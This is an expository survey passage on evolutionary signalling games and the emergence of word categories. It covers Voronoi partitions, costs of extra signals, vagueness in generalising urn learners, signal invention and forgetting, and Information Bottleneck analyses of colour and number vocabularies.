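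The groups in a Voronoi partition are always convex. A convex group contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members, so on a scale it is an unbroken stretch. If a map with two schools is divided by which school is nearer, the boundary is a straight line, and all the points on one side of it form a convex group. With more schools, each group is the overlap of several such sides, and an overlap of convex groups is also convex.

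When the loss is squared distance, the receiver's best act after a signal is the average of the states in which the sender uses it. In the example, if all states are equally likely, the states for A average 0.2, so the receiver's act after A is already the best one. The states for B run from 0.4 to 1 and average 0.7, so the receiver gains by moving that act from 0.6 to 0.7. The sender should then move the boundary to 0.45. As the two keep adjusting in this way, the boundary approaches 0.5 and the acts approach 0.25 and 0.75.

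Jäger studied games with a finite number of states under the replicator dynamics and found that in an asymptotically stable code, the sender's groups form a Voronoi partition around the receiver's acts (O'Connor 2014, *Evolving Perceptual Categories*). A population returns to such a code after a small disturbance. O'Connor adds that the acts must also be the receiver's best replies, because otherwise receivers could gain by changing them. Peter Gärdenfors had argued that simple adjectives in natural languages usually stand for convex regions of a "conceptual space". Jäger's result offers a reason why they would, so theorists of language need not assume it.

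There are exceptions in some similarity games in which every player both sends and receives. O'Connor cites personal correspondence from Elliott Wagner, who showed that certain codes in these games are Lyapunov stable even though their groups do not form a Voronoi partition. A population that starts close to such a code stays close but may not return to it exactly. Such codes can therefore evolve, but Wagner's results indicate that this is less likely when there are many states, as there are on most real scales.

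### Stable codes in two dimensions

*Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) extends the analysis to continuous spaces. It defines a Voronoi language as a code in which the sender always chooses the signal whose act is nearest to the state, and each act is the best response to the states that share its signal. It proves that the Voronoi languages that use every signal are exactly the strict Nash equilibria, in which any real change by one player alone lowers the payoff. The best possible code is always one of these, and a population that has reached it will stay close to it.

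On a line with equally likely states, there is only one Voronoi language for each number of signals, apart from swapping the signals, but in two dimensions there can be several. Suppose fruit varies in size and ripeness, each from 0 to 1, and there are two signals. Splitting the square of fruits down the middle gives an average loss of 5/48, or about 0.104, while a diagonal split gives 1/9, or about 0.111. Both are strict Nash equilibria, but the diagonal split is unstable. If some members of the population tilt the boundary slightly and adjust their acts to match, they do better with each other than the rest do, and the population moves towards a split down the middle.

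That split could separate large fruit from small or ripe fruit from unripe, and the two are equally good if the space is square. If differences in size matter slightly more, so that the space measures 1.1 by 1, the loss is about 0.109 when separating by size and about 0.122 when separating by ripeness. Both codes are still stable, so a population that starts out distinguishing ripe from unripe can get stuck with the worse one. It would escape only if the longer side were more than about 1.22 times the shorter. O'Connor (2016) similarly argues in *Games and Kinds* that words can respect the structure of the world and still be partly a matter of convention.

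Group size also depends on how often states occur. In the simulations by Jäger and colleagues, common states fell into smaller groups than rare ones, so the players distinguished most finely among the states they met most often.

### Each added signal gains less

On the scale from 0 to 1, with all states equally likely, the best code is easy to work out. Each act is at the midpoint of its group, and each boundary is halfway between two acts. Together, these conditions put every boundary halfway between its neighbours, so with k signals all the groups have length 1/k. The average squared distance from the midpoint of a stretch of length L is L²/12, which gives

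loss = 1/(12k²).

| Signals | Best acts | Average loss | Reduction from the last signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.0833 | |
| 2 | 1/4, 3/4 | 0.0208 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 | 0.0093 | 0.0116 |
| 4 | 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 | 0.0052 | 0.0041 |
| 5 | 1/10, 3/10, 1/2, 7/10, 9/10 | 0.0033 | 0.0019 |

The second signal removes three quarters of the original loss, but the fifth removes only about 2% of it. If every signal in the vocabulary has a cost, the cost of adding another eventually exceeds the loss it removes. Three signals are best at a cost of 0.01 per signal, and six are best at 0.001. This is a cost of keeping a signal available, for example in memory, whereas the costly signal in the earlier two-state game reduced the payoff each time the sender used it.

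O'Connor (2015), in *Ambiguity Is Kinda Good Sometimes*, proved that a finite vocabulary is best for any payoff that falls with distance and is never infinite. Going from n − 1 signals to n shortens the groups from 1/(n − 1) to 1/n. A stretch of length 1/n in the middle of each old group gives exactly the same payoff as one new group. These stretches match n − 1 of the n new groups, so the payoff can improve over only the remaining 1/n of the scale. As n grows, that share shrinks towards zero, and the gain eventually falls below any fixed amount deducted for each signal.

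One of O'Connor's examples has 100 states and a payoff of 100 minus the distance between state and act. Two signals are best if each one reduces the payoff by 5, and five are best if each reduces it by 1. With 1,000 states, a payoff of 1,000 minus the distance and a reduction of 1 per signal, the best number is 16. These figures fit the rule that the best number of signals is about √(N/4c), where N is the number of states and c is the reduction per signal. Under this rule, multiplying the number of states by ten only about triples the best number of signals.

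O'Connor calls a signal ambiguous if it covers several states in which different acts would be better. A vervet's hawk alarm is ambiguous because it does not distinguish a near hawk from a far one, but taking cover is a reasonable response to both. The word "dangerous" is ambiguous in a different way, because it covers both rattlesnakes and scheming co-workers. These call for quite different responses, so the listener needs context to choose between them.

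### A new signal between two old ones

In the two-state games, a new signal could only separate states that had shared a signal, but on a continuous scale it can also group states that had different signals. Suppose the players have two signals, with acts at 1/4 and 3/4 and a boundary at 1/2. A third signal becomes available, and the receiver happens to answer it with act 1/2. That act is the nearest to states between 3/8 and 5/8, so the sender does best to use the new signal for those states. The players then adjust in turn.

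| Step | Acts | Boundaries | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signals | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.02083 |
| Sender starts using the third | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 3/8, 5/8 | 0.01302 |
| Receiver adjusts | 3/16, 1/2, 13/16 | 3/8, 5/8 | 0.01009 |
| Sender adjusts | 3/16, 1/2, 13/16 | 11/32, 21/32 | 0.00948 |
| Receiver adjusts | 11/64, 1/2, 53/64 | 11/32, 21/32 | 0.00931 |
| After many rounds | 1/6, 1/2, 5/6 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.00926 |

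In each round, a lower boundary at b moves to (b + 1)/4, which divides its distance from 1/3 by four. Jäger and colleagues use a version of this procedure, with randomly drawn states, to find Voronoi languages by computer. They note that it is closely related to k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into groups.

The new group has members from both old ones. States 0.45 and 0.55 used to have different signals and now share one. Neither old category has simply split in two, so an observer who assumed that new words arise by dividing old categories would misread the change.

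The outcome doesn't depend on where the receiver first places the new act. Suppose the receiver answers the new signal with act 1/8 instead. At first, the sender uses the new signal only from 0 to 3/16, which splits the old lower group. But the old lower signal now covers only the states from 3/16 to 1/2, so the receiver moves its act for that signal up to about 0.34. In the next round, the sender uses this signal up to about 0.55, past the old boundary. The players end up with three equal groups again, because no other code with three signals is stable.

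Going from k signals to k + 1 moves every existing boundary, because no fraction between 0 and 1 is a multiple of both 1/k and 1/(k + 1). Going from two signals to four, however, keeps the boundary at 1/2 and cuts each old group in half.

A third signal can split an existing group cleanly when only a few states matter. Jäger's *Convex Meanings and Evolutionary Stability* describes a circular space in which four states, named after colours, are far more common than any others. Blue and green are the most similar pair, followed by red and yellow. From most to least common, the four states are red, green, blue and yellow, though the differences are slight.

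With two signals, the only stable partition groups red with yellow and green with blue. If the sender instead grouped red with blue and yellow with green, the receiver would do best to respond with the acts for red and green, the more common members of each pair. But blue is closer to green than to red, and yellow is closer to red than to green, so the sender would move blue into green's group and yellow into red's.

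With three signals, either red and yellow or green and blue can get separate signals while the other pair shares one. In a simulation of 20,000 generations, the population used separate signals for red and yellow and a shared one for green and blue in 18,847 generations. The old boundary between the pairs survives in both cases because no common states lie near it for a middle signal to cover. Jäger chose the positions and frequencies mainly for illustration.

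### Learners who blur the boundaries

The best codes have sharp boundaries, but ordinary words have borderline cases. Nobody can say exactly what temperature separates a cool day from a warm one. This vagueness has no benefit when sender and receiver want the same thing. In any given state, one signal leads to an act at least as good as the act the other leads to, so the sender loses nothing by always using that signal in that state. The economist Barton Lipman proved a general result of this kind, which makes it puzzling that vague words are so common.

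O'Connor (2013), in *The Evolution of Vagueness*, suggests that vagueness is a side effect of how people learn. Her simulations use urn learners in a similarity game with a line of numbered states. The payoff follows a bell curve, and her worked figures fit the formula

payoff = h × e^(−2d²/w²),

where h is the payoff for a perfect act, d is the distance between state and act, and w sets the width of the curve. Ordinary urn learners add balls only to the urns they have just used. O'Connor's generalising learners also reward similar behaviour. The sender adds some balls for the same signal to the urns for nearby states, and the receiver adds some balls for nearby acts. A second bell curve determines how quickly these extra rewards tail off.

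In an example game with ten states and two signals, h and w are both 5. The state is 5, the sender uses signal A and the receiver does act 6, which earns 4.61. If the second bell curve has a width of 2, the sender's urns change as follows.

| State | A balls added, ordinary learner | Next chance of A | A balls added, generalising learner | Next chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 0.62 | 62% |
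| 4 | 0 | 50% | 2.79 | 79% |
| 5 | 4.61 | 85% | 4.61 | 85% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 2.79 | 79% |
| 7 | 0 | 50% | 0.62 | 62% |

Both kinds of learner tend to group neighbouring states. Ordinary learners do so even though they learn each state separately, because an act that suits one state is also fairly good in the next. In a game with 20 states and three signals, ordinary learners had fairly sharp boundaries between groups after a million plays, while generalising learners had wide regions in which they used two signals.

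O'Connor measures the vagueness of a state as 1 minus the difference between the probabilities of its two most likely signals. A state in which the sender uses two signals equally often scores 1, and one in which it uses them 90% and 10% of the time scores 0.2. Vagueness, averaged over all states and 50 runs, increased with the width of generalisation. The same happened with 100 states and five signals.

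The boundary between two signals stays blurred because a success near it also reinforces the same signal for states on the other side. If signal A succeeds in state 7, the sender becomes more likely to use it in state 8, where signal B may work better. Successes with B in state 8 likewise make the sender more likely to use B in state 7.

Generalising still helps when there is a lot to learn and little time. With 1,000 states, four signals and a million plays, learners with a generalisation width of 20 earned 89% of the best possible payoff, while those who learned each state separately earned 41%. In such a run, each state comes up only about 1,000 times, and the receiver has 1,000 acts to choose from after each signal. With 200 states and 40 signals, the widest generalisation did best after 100,000 plays, a moderate width after a million, and a narrow one after ten million. Wide generalisation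 also did relatively better with fewer signals, because there were fewer boundaries to blur.

O'Connor acknowledges that a more sophisticated learning rule might be both fast and precise. But generalisation needs little intelligence and is common in real learners. In 1960, Mednick and Freedman reviewed 127 studies of it, with subjects ranging from birds to humans. Some philosophers would object that the simulated signals are not fully vague, because each state has an exact probability for each signal. With a word like "bald", it is unclear even where the borderline cases begin.

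In the bird-language model, a play in one state never changed the sender's score for the other, whereas a generalising sender also updates its scores for nearby states. An experimenter could detect this by rewarding a signal in one state and then testing neighbouring states. The result would not show that the sender represents a category, because the extra rewards depend only on distance and spread across a boundary as easily as within a group. An agent that represented the group might instead apply what it learned to every member of the group and to nothing outside it.

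### Similar payoffs and similar things

O'Connor's 2014 paper also applies similarity games to perception within a single organism. The state is something in the organism's surroundings, the signal is a process inside it that includes its perceptual experience, and the act is its behaviour. If perceptual categories evolve like the groups in these games, they should usually be convex. One might conclude that they group things that really are alike.

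O'Connor argues that the distance between states enters the game only through the payoffs. A list of states, a list of acts and a payoff for each combination describe the game completely, without specifying any distances. If each act earns the same payoff in two states, those states belong at the same point on the scale, however different they are in other ways. The groups of states that share a signal therefore track similarity of payoff, much as some alarm calls group predators by how to escape them.

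The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman draws a stronger conclusion. "Fitness, not accuracy, is the objective function optimized by evolution," he wrote in 2009. His interface theory holds that perceptions are like icons on a computer screen, which are useful but look nothing like the machine's workings. If the theory is right, we have no reason to think that perceptual categories track the structure of the world. In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, defenders of the theory apply it even to neurons, which they call "icons in the interface of H. sapiens".

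Hoffman's case draws on models of competition for resources. O'Connor reports that *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) showed that perceptual strategies that don't mirror the world can outperform strategies that do. Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, reconstructs the argument with bananas. Their colour runs from green through yellow to black, and their food value is highest in the middle. An agent with four signals must choose one of three bananas and takes the one whose signal ranks highest. If the signals must follow the order of the colours, the agent gets an average food value of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one signal can stand for both greenish and blackish bananas of similar food value, the average rises to 0.67.

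Such a group is not convex on the colour scale, because it leaves out the yellow bananas in between, although it is an unbroken stretch on a scale of food value. The example therefore supports O'Connor's claim that categories track payoff, but it doesn't establish Hoffman's conclusion.

O'Connor replies that, to reach that conclusion, Hoffman must also assume that payoffs have little to do with how the world is. This is implausible. A leopard 20 feet away and one 21 feet away are physically very similar situations, and the same escape suits both. Very similar things usually have similar payoffs, so perceptual categories will usually group them together. They may also group very different things, such as leopards and human hunters, if the same escape works for both. Likewise, in colour vision, surfaces that reflect light in nearly the same way look alike, but so do some that reflect it quite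 differently.

Martínez objects to the banana argument on other grounds, because it assumes that the agent relies on a single cue. If the best response also depends on context that the sender doesn't know, the sender can't tell how useful each banana would be, so it does better to report the colour and let the receiver combine this with other information. *Between Interface and Truth* similarly concludes that when agents use one fixed encoding for many tasks, selection preserves exactly the distinctions that those tasks require. For example, someone who only eats bananas immediately can treat green and black ones alike, but someone who also buys them for next week needs to tell them apart.

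## Learners that invent and forget signals

In the games so far, the modeller decided how many signals there were and when another became available. In *Inventing new signals*, Alexander, Skyrms and Zabell (2012) leave both decisions to the sender by adding one special ball to each of its urns. Their model can therefore represent a signal that nobody has used yet, which the bird-language simulation could not.

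### The black ball

As before, the sender has an urn for each state. Every urn now contains a black ball, which means "try a new signal", and may contain nothing else at the start. Ventura's *Signaling in an Unknown World* describes what happens when the sender draws the black ball.

1. The sender sends a signal that it has never used before.
2. The receiver sets up an urn for this signal, with one ball for each act, and draws an act at random.
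3. If the act is right, the sender puts the black ball back and adds a ball of a new colour, which stands for the new signal. The receiver adds a ball for the act.
4. If the act is wrong, the sender puts the black ball back and adds nothing, and the new signal disappears.

With N possible acts, the players keep a new signal with probability 1/N, whether the state lacks a useful signal or already has a perfect one.

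The urn always holds exactly one black ball, so inventions become rarer as coloured balls are added. If it holds r coloured balls, the chance of drawing the black one is 1/(r + 1), which is 1/4 with three coloured balls and 1/1,000 with 999. But an urn gains at most one ball per play, so the chance of an invention on the nth play in a state is at least 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A sender that played forever would therefore invent infinitely many signals. Freeborn (2022), in *The Invention of New Strategies in Bargaining Games*, proves a similar result for players who invent new demands when dividing a resource.

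Ventura writes that the new ball goes only into the urn for the state in which the sender tried the signal. Read literally, this means that a sender that starts with only black balls cannot pool, because no signal can ever get into a second urn. But Ventura also writes that the players lose a signal when its reinforcement reaches zero "in all states", which suggests that a successful signal can become available in other states too. In that case, the sender could still pool, but inventing signals would give it a way to stop. The calculations below follow the literal description.

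### Two states that share a signal

Suppose two equally likely states share signal A. The sender's urn for each state contains one black ball and three A balls, and the receiver's urn for A contains three balls for each act, so the players succeed half the time.

State 2 now comes up. The sender has a 1/4 chance of drawing the black ball and sending a new signal, B. The receiver has not yet learned a response to B, so it has a 1/2 chance of choosing act 2. A play in state 2 therefore has a 1/8 chance of adding a new signal to the vocabulary.

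The table shows a successful invention and four further plays, with made-up draws.

| Play | State | Signal | Act | State 1 urn (black, A) | State 2 urn (black, A, B) | Signal A urn (act 1, act 2) | Signal B urn (act 1, act 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 3, 3 | None |
| 1 | 2 | B (new) | 2 (right) | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1 | A | 1 (right) | 1, 4 | 1, 3, 1 | 4, 3 | 1, 2 |
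| 3 | 2 | A | 1 (wrong) | 1, 4 | 1, 3, 1 | 4, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 2 | B | 2 (right) | 1, 4 | 1, 3, 2 | 4, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 1 | A | 1 (right) | 1, 5 | 1, 3, 2 | 5, 3 | 1, 3 |

In state 2, signal B now succeeds with probability 3/4 and signal A with probability 3/8. The overall chance of success has risen from 50% to about 56%.

B is useful from the start because the sender never sends it in state 1, so the receiver can only learn act 2 from its successes with B. Meanwhile, A comes to stand for state 1 alone, although the sender has learned nothing new about state 1.

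A sender is much more likely to invent a signal early than late. As long as the receiver answers A with each act half the time, A and a new signal are equally likely to succeed in state 2. If the urn for that state holds r A balls, the next reward there therefore comes from an invention with probability 1/(r + 1). With three A balls, the chance that none of the next three rewards comes from an invention is 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/2, so the sender has an even chance of gaining a new signal within about six plays in that state. A sender with 3,000 A balls would need 3,000 more rewards, or about 6,000 plays in that state, for the same chance.

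A signal invented late also spreads slowly. If B always succeeds in state 2 and A succeeds half the time, B balls multiply by about a hundred in the time A balls take to multiply by ten. If there is one B ball and three A balls at the start, B catches up when there are about nine of each, but if there are 1,000 A balls, B catches up only when there are about a million of each.

### Fewer traps and more synonyms

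Alexander and colleagues found that invention helps learners avoid both total and partial pooling. In Barrett's failed run with three states, for example, the next play had about a one in 13 billion chance of succeeding in state 3 with a signal other than the one that state shared with state 2. If the urn for state 3 had also contained a black ball, the next play would have had about a one in 1.1 million chance of succeeding in that state with a new signal. That chance is still tiny, but it is more than 10,000 times higher because the receiver has not already learned a different response to a new signal.

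Invention helps less in the bargaining game than in signalling games. In Freeborn's 10,000 runs of the bargaining game, each lasting 100,000 turns, the players wasted about 15% of the resource on average. A newly invented demand has to fit the demands that the other player has already learned to make, whereas a receiver has learned nothing yet about a new signal.

Learners that invent signals also produce synonyms. Suppose there are N equally likely states, each of which already has a perfect signal. After T plays, each of the sender's urns contains about T/N coloured balls, so the sender draws the black ball with probability about N/T. The new signal succeeds with probability 1/N, so the chance of adding a synonym is about 1/T per play, however many states there are. Between the thousandth play and the hundred-thousandth, the players would therefore add an average of about ln 100, or 4.6,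 signals they don't need.

### Forgetting balls or forgetting colours

Alexander and colleagues tried two ways of trimming the vocabulary. In both, the sender has a fixed probability of forgetting at the end of each round. When it forgets, it first chooses one of its urns at random. If it forgets by ball, it then discards a random ball from that urn. If it forgets by colour, it chooses one of the colours in the urn with equal probability and discards one ball of that colour.

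According to Ventura, only forgetting by colour made signalling more efficient. Forgetting by ball left the learners with a growing stock of signals that they often didn't use.

To see why, suppose A and B are perfect synonyms for one state, whose urn contains 90 A balls and 10 B balls. All states are equally common, and the probability of forgetting is 0.3 per round. The table gives the average change in the number of balls for each play in this state, ignoring the black ball.

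| Signal | Gain from rewards | Net change when forgetting by ball | Net change when forgetting by colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.90 | +0.63 | +0.75 |
| B | +0.10 | +0.07 | −0.05 |

When the sender forgets by ball, both signals lose 30% of what they gain, so A stays nine times as common as B and both survive. When it forgets by colour, each signal loses 0.15 balls per play. A easily makes up for this loss, but B does not and eventually disappears. Alexander (2014), in *Learning to signal in a dynamic world*, reports that learning with invention and forgetting often produced systems that were efficient and minimal, with no unnecessary signals.

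Forgetting by colour can also destroy useful inventions. A new signal starts with a single ball, and the sender is as likely to throw that ball away as to throw away a ball from an old signal that has a thousand. The risk is the same whether the new signal is a pointless synonym or the only one that could separate two states. The useful signal earns rewards more often than the old signal once the sender draws it, but the sender may forget it before then.

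### Worlds that change and grow

Learners face a harder task if the world changes. Alexander studied games in which the right act for a state can change and games in which new states appear. Learners using plain urn learning or the 2012 model did not learn to signal in such a world. Learners who discounted the past did, although the meanings of their signals drifted.

A learner discounts the past by slightly reducing the weight of every habit on each turn. If the reduction is 1% and a habit receives a reward of 1 every turn, its weight cannot exceed 100. When the right act changes, the old habit fades within a few hundred turns. Without discounting, a habit with a weight of 100,000 would keep nearly all its influence for many thousands of turns.

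Discounting was not enough when new states kept arriving at a constant rate. Ventura reports Alexander's finding that at or above a certain rate of arrival, the success rate falls towards zero. Suppose one new state arrives every 100 plays and all states are equally likely. After a million plays there are 10,000 states and 10,000 acts. Each state comes up about once in 10,000 plays, and a guess is right one time in 10,000. At that rate, the first success for a new state would take about 100 million plays, and many more states would arrive in the meantime.

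In Ventura's own model, new states arrive ever more slowly. The model draws states from a Hoppe urn, a standard model of how naturalists discover new species. The urn starts with one black ball. Drawing it introduces a new state and adds a ball for that state, while drawing a known state's ball adds another ball for that state. The chance of a new state on the nth play is 1/n, so the players meet about 11 states in 50,000 plays on average, compared with 500 if one arrived every 100 plays. States that have come up often are also more likely to come up again, so the players get plenty of practice with them.

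The sender and receiver invent signals as in the 2012 model. Ventura compared forgetting by colour with a harsher rule under which they lose a whole signal at once. The results are averages over 100 runs of 50,000 plays each.

| What the players forget | Probability per play | Number of signals | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball of a colour | 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9 | Rises, then levels off | High, but lower with more forgetting |
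| A whole signal | 0.00001 | Keeps rising | High |
| A whole signal | 0.001 | Rises, then levels off | High |
| A whole signal | 0.1 | Does not steadily rise | No better than chance |

Ventura concludes that the players must balance invention against forgetting. How carefully they must do this depends on what they forget. When they forget by colour, they lose at most one ball per play and gain one with every success, so they communicate well even when the probability of forgetting is 0.9. When they forget whole signals, a probability of 0.1 means they lose a signal every ten plays on average, along with everything both players have learned about it. At 0.00001 they hardly forget at all, losing an average of only half a signal per run.

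Even a successful vocabulary may have no settled signal for rare states. Suppose there are ten states and the probability of forgetting by colour is 0.3. When the sender forgets, it chooses each urn equally often, so an urn with coloured balls loses one on 3% of plays. If a state comes up on less than 3% of plays, its urn loses balls faster than it can gain them, even if every play in that state succeeds, so the urn keeps returning to just the black ball.

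The sender then sends a different new signal each time the rare state occurs, rather than grouping that state with others, and the receiver guesses. An observer would see only a series of unrelated signals, not the category of rare states that emerged in Barrett and LaCroix's simulations with two signals. If a newly invented signal could spread to other states' urns, the sender might pool rare states.

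Ventura also compares the model with natural languages, where a few words are very common and most are rare. The simulated signals show the same pattern, but only when the states do. When Ventura made all states equally likely to gain a ball after each play, the pattern disappeared, although the players still learned to communicate. Word frequencies may therefore depend partly on what people need to talk about, which can differ from what they encounter most. For example, "gold" is about three times as common as "dirt" in a large collection of American English texts.

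Common signals also tended to be older than rare ones, as common words tend to be in real languages. Ventura suggests that rare signals are more likely to be lost by chance. However, Ventura counted how often the players used each signal over the whole run, which gave older signals more time to be used. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if common and rare signals disappeared at the same rate.

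### What invention leaves unexplained

Paternotte, reviewing Skyrms, objects that a modeller can always add invention with an adjustable rate and then, if there are too many signals, add forgetting with another adjustable rate. The more such mechanisms a model has, the less it explains. Ventura's results partly counter this objection, because communication succeeds over a wide range of forgetting rates, at least when the players forget by colour.

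The model also assumes that the sender can always add another signal that the receiver can tell apart from the rest. If a species' vocal tract or noise limits it to a few calls, drawing a black ball cannot add another.

In Ventura's model, the sender and receiver also stay coordinated with no explanation of how. As a simplification, Ventura assumes that they discover each new state together. When the last ball for a signal disappears from the sender's urns, the receiver's urn for that signal disappears too, although the receiver has no way of knowing what the sender has forgotten.

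The model gives the receiver a new urn for each new signal but does not explain how the receiver recognises a signal as new. A real listener who hears an unusual call has to decide whether it is a new call or a poor version of an old one, and can go wrong either way. In the two-state example, a receiver who heard B as A would respond as it usually does to A, so the sender's new distinction would have no effect. A receiver who took every hoarse or hurried A for a new signal would go back to guessing each time. The decision would be especially hard if new signals began as altered copies of old ones, as Fukunoue and Narikiyo suggest. The receiver therefore needs a way to group sounds into signals before it can learn which states those signals stand for.

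## Colour and number words in people, populations and neural networks

People can always coin new words, just as some learners can invent new signals, yet languages typically have few words for colours. The World Color Survey records how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name 330 colour chips, and a handful of words often covers all the chips. Finer distinctions may take more effort than they are worth.

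### The price of a distinction

The Information Bottleneck is a principle for balancing a vocabulary's complexity against how much it conveys. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced it in 1999 as a general method of compressing information, and Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues applied it to colour words in 2018. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), researchers have also applied it to words such as "this" and "that", and to tense.

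In this framework, a meaning is the speaker's belief about the state, which may be uncertain. Someone who glimpses a scarf in dim light may think that it is probably scarlet but possibly crimson. The principle uses three quantities:

- Complexity is how much the choice of word depends on the meaning, in bits. It is the average of log₂[q(w|m)/q(w)], where q(w|m) is the probability of word w given meaning m, and q(w) is how often the speaker uses the word overall.
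- Accuracy is how many bits the word tells a listener about the actual state, if the listener knows how the speaker uses words.
- The weight β is how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth.

The best vocabulary for a given β has the lowest value of

complexity − β × accuracy.

If each meaning always gets the same word, complexity equals the Shannon information that LaCroix used to compare partitions. LaCroix used it to measure what the receiver learns, but here lower complexity is better.

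Suppose there are four equally common shades: scarlet, crimson, navy and cobalt. A speaker who sees one of them in dim light is 70% sure of it, gives a 20% chance to the other shade of the same colour, and gives 5% to each of the other two. Before hearing a word, the listener has 2 bits of uncertainty. After hearing a word for both reds, the listener gives scarlet and crimson 45% each and the blues 5% each. That leaves 1.47 bits of uncertainty, so the word conveys 0.53 bits.

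| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | Total at β = 1.5 | Total at β = 3 | Total at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, blue | 1 | 0.53 | 0.20 | −0.59 | −2.19 |
| Scarlet, crimson, blue | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.54 | −0.41 | −2.32 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.23 | −2.46 |

One word is best when β is 1.5, two when it is 3, and four when it is 6. The second word adds 1 bit of complexity and 0.53 bits of accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if β is above 1/0.53, or about 1.9. Splitting red into scarlet and crimson adds half a bit of complexity but only 0.11 bits of accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if β is above about 4.7.

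The thresholds are lower if speakers can mix their words, because they can then start with a weak distinction. Suppose they use the second word slightly more often for blues than for reds. Their beliefs about whether a shade is red or blue are right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, so the difference in word use is only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as large when measured against the actual shade. For small differences, complexity and accuracy both grow with the square of the difference, so the gain in accuracy is 0.8², or 0.64, of the gain in complexity. The distinction is therefore worth making once β exceeds 1/0.64, or about 1.56. By a similar calculation, a distinction within the reds or the blues becomes worth making at about 3.6.

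When β is 1 or less, the accuracy gained from a distinction, weighted by β, never outweighs the complexity it adds. A listener cannot learn more from a word about the actual state than about the speaker's belief, so accuracy never exceeds complexity.

The principle also favours grouping similar shades. A vocabulary with one word for scarlet and navy and another for crimson and cobalt would have the same complexity as one with "red" and "blue", but its accuracy would be only 0.19 bits.

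Speakers with two words for four shades may therefore need a third word they don't have, or they may have no use for one. An observer could find out which by offering them another word. Speakers who were short of words would adopt it, while speakers with a β of 3 would ignore it or use it as a synonym. Under this principle, synonyms add no complexity when a speaker chooses between them at random, as with "sofa" and "couch". In O'Connor's similarity games, by contrast, every extra signal reduced the payoff by a fixed amount.

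Real colour vocabularies are coarse on this measure. In *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) report that the complexity of colour naming in the World Color Survey languages ranges from 0.84 to 2.65 bits. The upper figure is about what six equally common words with sharp boundaries would need. A separate word for each of the 330 colour chips would need 8.4 bits if the chips were equally common.

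Zaslavsky and colleagues found that these languages lie close to the theoretical bound, the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. But researchers calculate a language's distance from the bound for every β and report the smallest, without measuring β in the speakers. A language can therefore score well whether or not its speakers weigh accuracy against complexity.

### Number words that nobody optimised

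Imel, Futrell and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based imitation dynamics can yield efficiently compressed population-level vocabularies*, tested whether a population could get close to the bound just by copying successful behaviour. They used a similarity game, in which a near miss earns part of the payoff, and added noise. The states were the numbers from 0 to 99, all equally common, and there were 100 words, so every number could have its own.

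A round might go like this:

1. The actual number is 50, but the sender perceives 51.
2. The sender uses its word for 51.
3. The receiver takes the word to mean 48.
4. The receiver makes a slip and acts on 49.
5. Both earn e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between the actual number and the one the receiver acts on. Here d is 1.

The parameter γ sets how strict the game is. At γ = 0 every answer earns the full payoff, and at very high values only an exact answer earns anything. A second parameter, α, sets the noise. Imel and colleagues kept it at 0.5, so players perceive the right number about 40% of the time, a number one too high about 24% of the time, and a number one too low about 24% of the time.

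The senders and receivers form two very large populations. Each sender has one word for each number it perceives, and each receiver has one number for each word. They revise these habits by imitation, following a rule from an earlier study of vagueness by Franke and Correia:

new share of a word ∝ share that imitators observe × its expected payoff.

Imitation is imprecise because the imitator and the speaker it copies may perceive the same number differently. With this much noise, their perceptions match only about 28% of the time. If every number had its own word, an imitator who perceived 50 would pick up the word for 50 with probability 0.28 and the words for 49 and 51 with probability 0.22 each, before payoffs are taken into account. Words therefore spread to neighbouring numbers, much as they did among O'Connor's generalising learners.

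Imel and colleagues ran the game with 100 values of γ, from 10⁻⁸ to 10, and eight random starting points for each. Almost all of the 800 runs settled within 100,000 steps, and their vocabularies came close to the bound. Higher values of γ led to more complex and accurate vocabularies. The table gives the payoffs for three values of γ and, for each, the β of the optimal vocabulary closest to the one that emerged.

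| γ | Payoff if off by 1 | Payoff if off by 10 | Payoff if off by 30 | Closest β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.407 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.368 | 0.0001 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1.51 |

So γ has much of the same effect as β, although the model does not connect them mathematically. If listeners need only a rough idea of the number, the population settles on a few broad words, and the rest of the 100 words have no distinctions to mark.

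Even with stricter payoffs, no population developed a separate word for every number. A vocabulary with one word per number would have an accuracy of about 4.61 bits, but no population reached 4 bits, even when separate words would have earned the most. The vocabularies also fell further short of the bound as γ rose. Imel and colleagues attribute the limit on accuracy to noisy imitation. This is plausible, given how words spread to neighbouring numbers, but they would have to vary α to show how much of the limit is due to noise.

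No individual in the model tries to compress the vocabulary. Payoffs reward similarity between the actual number and the receiver's answer, with no penalty for complexity. Imel and colleagues measure the complexity of a vocabulary that combines habits from across the whole population, and it may not match any single sender's. They suggest that noisy imitation keeps complexity down indirectly by softening the boundaries between words.

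Senders and receivers can also get near an efficient trade-off without noisy imitation. *The evolution of efficient compression in signaling games* (Imel, 2023), an earlier study with ten numbers and ten signals, used ordinary urn learning and the standard replicator dynamics, without noise. Both typically led close to the best trade-off between complexity and average squared error, a measure related to the Information Bottleneck.

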